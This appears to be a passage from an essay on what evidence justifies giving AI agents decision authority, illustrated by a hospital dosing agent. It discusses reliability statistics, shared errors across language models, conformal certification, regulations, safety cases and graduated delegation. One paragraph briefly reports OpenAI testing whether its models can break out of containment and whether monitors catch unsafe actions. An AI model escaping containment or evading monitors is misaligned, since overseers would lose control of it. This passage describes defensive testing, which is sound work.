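Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least *t* more is

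*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of another *t*₀ hours without failure is therefore one half. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't shorten the wait much. Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. By the 130th, it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Updating an agent's language model carries the same risk, so an agent whose developer updates the model every few months needs another long run after each update.

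Computers can now easily simulate many years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* that the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that checks the results can be trusted. If a checker notices only half of an agent's wrong doses, 3,000 trials with no detected errors support an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the true error rate, not 1 in 1,000.

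### Can other evidence fill the gap?

A hospital may have other reasons to trust an agent, such as the success of the developer's earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* earlier systems met their targets, and the observer had no prior opinion of the developer, the next one has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of doing so. After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance of failure. This calculation also assumes that the new system is like the old ones, which is doubtful for a new kind of language model. Strong prior beliefs would help more, but they need evidence too. An observer who tests a system for a thousand hours and then expects it to run for a million hours without failure must have expected roughly that before the test.

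A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. But it applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Nobody can write a formula that gives the right dose for every patient, so nobody can prove that an agent always finds it. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that formal methods are practical only for systems whose designers planned for them.

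A hospital can therefore limit proof to a small, separate program that blocks the most dangerous orders, since proof is feasible there. If this program reduces the worst harm the agent can do from 1,000 times the gain from a right order to 50 times that gain, the agent needs about 150 clean trials instead of 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend isolating safety functions in simple subsystems and arranging the surroundings so that complex software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable.

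An organisation can gather the missing evidence by introducing an agent in stages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and predictability before it moves an agent from a closed pilot to real work. The hospital can then widen the agent's role as its record grows. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent with 3,000 failure-free hours has a 91% chance of another 300, but only a 50% chance of another 3,000. Evidence about a popular agent could build up quickly, since a million copies running around the clock would log 3 billion hours in about four months. But the public would bear the risk during those months, and someone would have to notice every failure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society may allow looser requirements early in a system's life, as long as it treats this as a decision about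 acceptable risk and doesn't pretend that the technical evidence is stronger than it is.

Redundancy seems to offer the largest gain. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that vote once a second, each wrong once in a million runs. The vote fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

3*p*² − 2*p*³,

or about 3 in a trillion per run and 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from 0 to about 1 in 100.

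Testing can't show which figure is right. Suppose each of the three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and at least two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. That is over 300 times as often as if they failed independently, but a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one joint failure. The independence assumption has been inaccurate where joint failures are common enough to count. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

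### Copies that share their errors

Copies of one language model are less suited to voting than programs written by separate teams, because the copies have the same weights. If the model has learned a wrong dose limit for a drug, every copy has the same error.

Voting among copies of a model removes random slips, but it can reinforce an error the model makes most of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from taking the most common of several answers. But suppose a model gives the right dose for one patient in 40% of attempts and the same wrong dose in the other 60%. A majority of 11 attempts is then right only 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. A pharmacist who saw only the winning dose might trust it more because 101 copies had voted, although the extra votes made it more likely to be wrong.

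Different models share fewer errors, but still many. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both wrong as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 2.5% of the time if ρ is 0.3. The second model is still useful, since it disagrees with about half of the better model's errors. At the low error rates that high stakes require, correlation does more damage. If each model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, independence implies one joint error in a million, but a correlation of 0.3 would make it 300 in a million.

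Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues used activation probes to read the verdicts of 15 open models on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, which a hospital would prefer to use.

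Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effective independent votes is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Because the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was 0.39, nine judges gave only as much evidence as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since an answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

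Even the error correlation between each pair of models doesn't determine how often all the models will be wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated. All three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations, so no vote among their answers could be right more than 94.8% of the time. Votes often fall well short of this kind of limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

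A hospital can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it doesn't show that the models are independent.

### Conformal prediction

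An agent can also give several possible answers instead of one. *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing how many answers to give so that the set contains a right one at least as often as the user requires. It needs past cases with known answers, called the calibration set, but no access to the network. The simple version below follows *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026). Suppose a hospital knows the right dose for each of 19 past patients and wants sets that contain the right dose 90% of the time.

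1. It asks the agent for each patient's dose ten times and ranks the answers from most to least common.
2. It gives each patient a score, the rank of the right dose. Suppose the score is 1 for 15 patients, 2 for three and 3 for one.
3. It puts the *n* scores in order and picks number (*n* + 1) × 90%, rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 2.
4. For a new patient, it asks ten times again and keeps the two most common answers. If the agent suggests a reduced dose seven times and a full dose three times, the set contains both.

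The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the ordering. The chance that it is among the 18 lowest is 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise it. This holds however bad the agent is, though a worse agent produces larger sets.

The right dose may not be among the ten answers. Mouzouni therefore adds "none of these" to the end of each ranking and treats it as the right answer when the right answer is missing. The guarantee is then that at least 90% of sets contain either an acceptable answer or the warning "none of these".

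The 90% is an average over cases like those in the calibration set, not a guarantee for any particular patient. If patients with failing kidneys made up 2% of the total, the sets could miss the right dose for all of them and still reach 90% overall by including it for 92% of the others. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to the cases a hospital would most like to delegate. If the agent acts alone whenever its set contains a single answer, and half the sets do, up to 20% of those answers could be wrong.

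The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate with any one set can be lower. Mouzouni calculates that with 50 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the true rate falls below 85% about 11% of the time. Conformal prediction also still needs many trials when errors must be rare. If the hospital wants prediction sets that miss at most once in 1,001 cases, it needs at least 1,000 calibration cases for the procedure to set a threshold.

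### Certifying an agent from outside

Mouzouni uses the same scores to certify AI systems that users can access only by sending questions. The *reliability level* is the number of calibration cases in which the most common answer was acceptable, divided by *n* + 1. In the hospital example it is 15/20, or 75%.

Across five models and five public tests, the levels ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on a general knowledge exam to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on questions that invite common misconceptions. The 96.8% figure is weak evidence because GPT-4.1 also graded the answers. On school mathematics, which has an answer key, GPT-4.1's level was 94.6%, with a 95% lower limit of 92.9%.

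Newer models would probably do better than these old ones, but the size of the calibration sets also limits what the method can certify. Even 500 right answers out of 500 would give a lower limit of only 99.4%, which is too low for a decision where a wrong act does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good.

Mouzouni lists further limits. The experiments used single questions and answers, not long tasks with tools. The public tests may have been in the models' training data, and the certificate no longer holds if the model or the kind of case changes. The warning "none of these" is also imprecise. Once the threshold reaches 2, the warning appears whenever all ten answers agree, and on three of the five tests it appeared in 72% to 90% of GPT-4.1's sets. Mouzouni advises users in medicine, law and finance never to treat the reliability level as the only evidence of safety.

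*CORE-RL* (2026) describes a similar certificate for systems that learn to control something, such as a robot, by trial and error. It counts safety violations and tasks that end early, and repeats the tests under disturbances. Nobody has yet tried the certificate in real use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that developers could train agents to score well on such measures without fixing the underlying faults, and treats good scores as necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

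### Decisions with no comparable cases

A hospital deciding whether to evacuate before a flood has no set of similar floods to test an agent on, but it can test the agent on parts of the decision. River forecasts, ambulance journeys and generator failures all have long records, so the agent's predictions about each can be checked many times. The agent may still be wrong about how the parts affect each other. For example, an agent with thousands of good river forecasts may overlook that the same water would close the road the ambulances need. Littlewood and Strigini raise this problem for any estimate that combines the reliability of components, because the combined model may leave something out.

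If the agent's forecasts of 200 unrelated one-off events were well calibrated, that is also a reason to take its flood forecast seriously. But it is hard to know whether the flood is similar enough to those events for that record to apply, and 200 cases are little evidence about rare, severe mistakes.

The hospital may not need a precise probability. Suppose evacuating would kill two of the frailest patients on average, while a flood would kill 100 people if everyone stayed. Evacuating is better if the chance of a flood is above 2%. If the agent's estimate is 30%, the hospital should evacuate even if the true chance is only a tenth of that. If the estimate is 3%, the decision would reverse if the true chance were half that, so the hospital should look for more evidence. Littlewood and Strigini recommend at least this kind of worst-case check when nobody can establish how reliable a system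 is.

Small, reversible steps can reduce how much depends on one judgement. The hospital can reserve ambulances and move intensive-care patients first, then wait for the next river reading. It also has less reason to delegate a decision that comes up only once, since asking a person takes little time, and that person can catch the AI's mistakes if the AI only advises. Delegation makes more sense if the water could arrive before anyone can meet. People can then choose in advance the river level that triggers an evacuation, and a simple gauge can apply the rule.

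## What evidence have regulators and professions accepted?

When a river gauge triggers an evacuation, people have already given an instrument the authority to decide. Medicine, transport and the armed forces have given some authority to far more complicated machines, and the kinds of evidence they required first differed widely between fields.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists traditionally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 105,934 women that compared this with AI-supported reading. The AI, a commercial program called Transpara, marked suspicious areas on the images and scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams with a high-risk score went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.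 *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share read by one radiologist at about 90%.

The AI decided only whether a second radiologist would read an exam. A radiologist still read every exam, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. The table also includes group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

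| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that screening with AI support was not much worse than screening without it, which Gommers and colleagues defined as an interval-cancer rate at most 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support passed narrowly. The trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases", but there were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily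 be chance. The results are also compatible with 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Many Swedish regions have started to use the method anyway. It cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening. If screening had found only 5.0 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, with the same 1.55 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 5.0/(5.0 + 1.55), or 76%. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

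The trial tested radiologists and AI together, so it reveals little about how accurate the AI is by itself. A service can use the AI's score to sort exams, but a doctor can't read it as a probability of cancer. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* describes the score as calibrated, but this means that about a tenth of exams receive each value. About 8 women in 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer that doctors found at or after screening. Even if all of their exams had scored 10, only about 8% of the exams with that score would have been from women with cancer.

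A threshold that works in one place may need adjusting in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist. Both figures are low partly because the study counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. They found a distribution shift there, and the threshold needed recalibrating. If the system had been making decisions, the first sign of the shift might have been a change in how many women it recalled.

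### US rules for medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA doesn't require a large randomised trial for every device. Equivalence can be a weak test of a world model, because two devices can perform similarly on average but fail on different patients.

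In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina to determine whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. The supporting evidence included a study of 900 patients, in which it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and about 90% of those without. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor, which is a simple form of abstention. It screens only for diabetic retinopathy, so a negative result doesn't rule out other eye diseases.

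Updates are a problem for any such authorisation because the evidence concerns the old version. Since December 2022, US law has let developers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes they intend to make and the tests each changed version must pass. They can then make those changes without a new application. The plan covers only foreseen changes, but a language model's abilities can change in unexpected ways.

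US law also exempts some software that advises doctors, as long as the doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The ward agent might qualify while it proposes doses, but not once it places orders itself. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors can judge a recommendation by its stated basis, which isn't true if the agent's stated reason isn't the real one.

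### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the developer measured it. Under Article 13, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate. This could reveal a failure like the ward agent's with patients in kidney failure, if the developer thinks to list that group. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require calibrated confidence.

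Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements cover the system's design and what overseers are able to do, so a hospital could meet them without counting how many wrong orders its overseers catch.

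The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, AI medical devices don't have to meet these duties as of December 2026.

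### Cars and weapons

UN Regulation No. 157 sets a more definite test for systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways while the person behind the wheel does something else. The system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. For cases where another car cuts in ahead, the regulation models this driver as taking 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the other car is 20 km/h slower, the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres in that time.

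The regulation also tests part of the system's model of itself. The system has to recognise when it is reaching its limits and ask the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it stops the car. A ward agent has no equally safe fallback, because withholding an antibiotic can also kill a patient. The model driver is also limited to situations that someone has described in advance.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09 (revised in 2023), requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Such tests are closer to the automated opponents that made the chess networks fail than to an ordinary test set. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or get further input from its operator. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again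 before use, and judge whether the evidence is enough. The directive sets no maximum error rate.

### Safety cases and outside audits

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can't list every situation in advance, so some are turning to *safety cases*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, defines these as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For the ward agent, the main claim might be that its gentamicin orders are at least as safe as the doctors'. This could rest on four smaller claims: that the agent recognises failing kidneys, that it hands over cases it is unsure about, that a separate program blocks the most dangerous doses, and that the hospital would notice if any of this changed.

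Setting out the argument lets a reviewer see where it is weak and how the doubts add up. If the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. The argument may also be incomplete, for example because nobody thought about what the agent does when the laboratory's computer is down.

In September, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for research, use by employees and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

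EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes the evidence OpenAI gathers at each stage of a model's development and release. During research, teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the isolated environments that contain new models. Before employees can use a model more widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company examines the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test its most capable models. OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, which suggests that the reviews affect its decisions.

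This evidence mostly concerns whether a model can be contained and supervised, but a hospital also needs to know whether the model's medical knowledge, such as its understanding of kidneys, is accurate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on severe risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. If a model gave a fatal dose to one patient in each of 100 hospitals, those deaths might not count as a severe risk because they would be separate incidents.

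Two practices in the framework would still be useful on a ward. OpenAI records why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A hospital could write down that its approval of the agent lapses if the neighbouring kidney unit closes or the developer updates the model. OpenAI has also treated a model as having a dangerous ability when it could not rule this out. The same caution would lead a hospital to make the opposite assumption when it delegates, and presume that the agent lacks a skill until someone has demonstrated it.

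A developer's safety case is more credible if someone else checks it. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor assesses it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

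The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on in December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. No date is set for the auditors to finish.

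Even a finished audit may be of limited use to a hospital. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, and a company with excellent controls could still have a model that is badly overconfident about drug doses. The audit would be more useful if it covered how the developer measures calibration, since the hospital could then rely more on the developer's figures.

### Authority that grows with a record

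Most of these standards grant a machine authority once, when it passes. Proposals for *graduated delegation* would let that authority grow or shrink over time. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the level of oversight should change with the task and circumstances. For example, an agent could draft an email freely but would face stricter limits on sending it.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, expresses authority as a weight α between 0 and 1:

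executed action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation).

The reference comes from a process that the organisation has already validated. The organisation ignores the AI when the weight α is 0 and delegates fully to it when α is 1. The weight depends mainly on the AI's validation record and on how uncertain and serious the situation is. The AI's stated confidence is recorded separately, so the AI can't gain authority just by sounding more certain.

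Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones, such as a fixed weight or a confidence threshold, in simulations and on historical market data. When the AI was persistently poor, a policy that quickly fell back on the reference did best. Dixon's policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, partly because it was built to maximise the measure used to score all six.

Averaging also suits investments better than medicine. Suppose a patient needs 300 mg of a drug if the kidneys are healthy and 100 mg if they are failing. If the agent recommends one dose and the hospital's protocol specifies the other, averaging them equally gives 200 mg, which is wrong either way. A hospital would do better to vary which actions the agent may take on its own.

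| What the agent may do | Example | What can still be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | It suggests a dose and a doctor decides | Everything, if the doctor really checks |
| Act after a delay | Its order takes effect in an hour unless someone cancels it | Any error that someone notices within the hour |
| Act at once on minor matters | It orders an extra blood test | Little, but the harm is small |
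| Act at once on serious matters | It starts a drug that can destroy the kidneys | Possibly nothing |

The threshold rule shows how much a delay helps. When a wrong order does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit on the agent's error rate is 1 in 1,001. If people catch and cancel 90% of wrong orders during the delay, the average harm falls to 100 times the gain, and the limit rises to about 1 in 101. The hospital then needs about a tenth as many trials to show that the agent meets the limit. But it also has to measure the share of wrong orders that people catch, and people may check less carefully as the agent's record improves.

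A good record at one level of authority is only partial evidence that an agent is ready for the next. While doctors approve every dose, the outcomes reflect their corrections as well as the agent's judgement, so the hospital has to score the agent's original proposals. If the agent has only ordered blood tests, its record doesn't show how it acts when a mistake would be permanent. Authority also has to be easy to withdraw. If the developer replaces the model, the agent should drop to a lower level until the new version has its own record.

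Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-consequence tasks, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that using a human is cheaper than using an AI system.

### Compared with whom?

One objection to holding AI systems to strict standards is that the people they would replace, or who would check them, are often not very accurate themselves. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first radiologist to read each mammogram found 63.7% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within two years. Regulators allow radiologists to screen even though their error rates are far higher than engineers would accept in aircraft.

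As the objection says, it is fair to compare an AI with what people actually achieve, but that depends on how they work. When two radiologists read the same Danish images and settled their disagreements, sensitivity was 73.9% and specificity was almost the same as with one reader. An AI that found 70% of cancers at that specificity would improve a service that uses one reader but worsen one that uses two.

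The comparison also applies to human review. Suppose an agent gets 2% of orders wrong. A tired pharmacist catches 30% of these errors but also spoils 1% of the good orders. The final error rate is

0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.4%,

so the review has made things slightly worse. Tomašev and colleagues mention two reasons why review can be weak. One person can supervise only so many agents without fatigue. And in aviation and medicine, large differences in authority or experience have kept people from speaking up, which could also happen to a junior pharmacist whose agent is nearly always right. A hospital can measure how good its review is by planting wrong orders in a copy of the ordering system and counting how many the reviewers catch.

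Some evidence supports removing people from part of the work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%. But exams that the AI flagged still went to a meeting of radiologists, so the AI alone would have decided only which women needed no further review.

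An AI system can also make fewer errors than people and still do more harm. Suppose doctors get 3% of orders wrong and their average error does 10 units of harm, while an agent gets 1% wrong and its average error does 50. The agent then does 0.5 units of harm per order, compared with the doctors' 0.3. Its errors are also less varied than doctors' errors, because every hospital that uses the same model shares them. A fair comparison has to cover how severe the errors are, how many can happen at once, and the results for each group of patients.

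The human baseline also becomes harder to measure once AI replaces human readers, because a screening service that stops using two readers no longer learns what they would have found. The service could keep the comparison up to date by sending a small random share of exams to two radiologists working without AI. The women whose exams were chosen might then get the worse reading, and the service would have to justify that to them.
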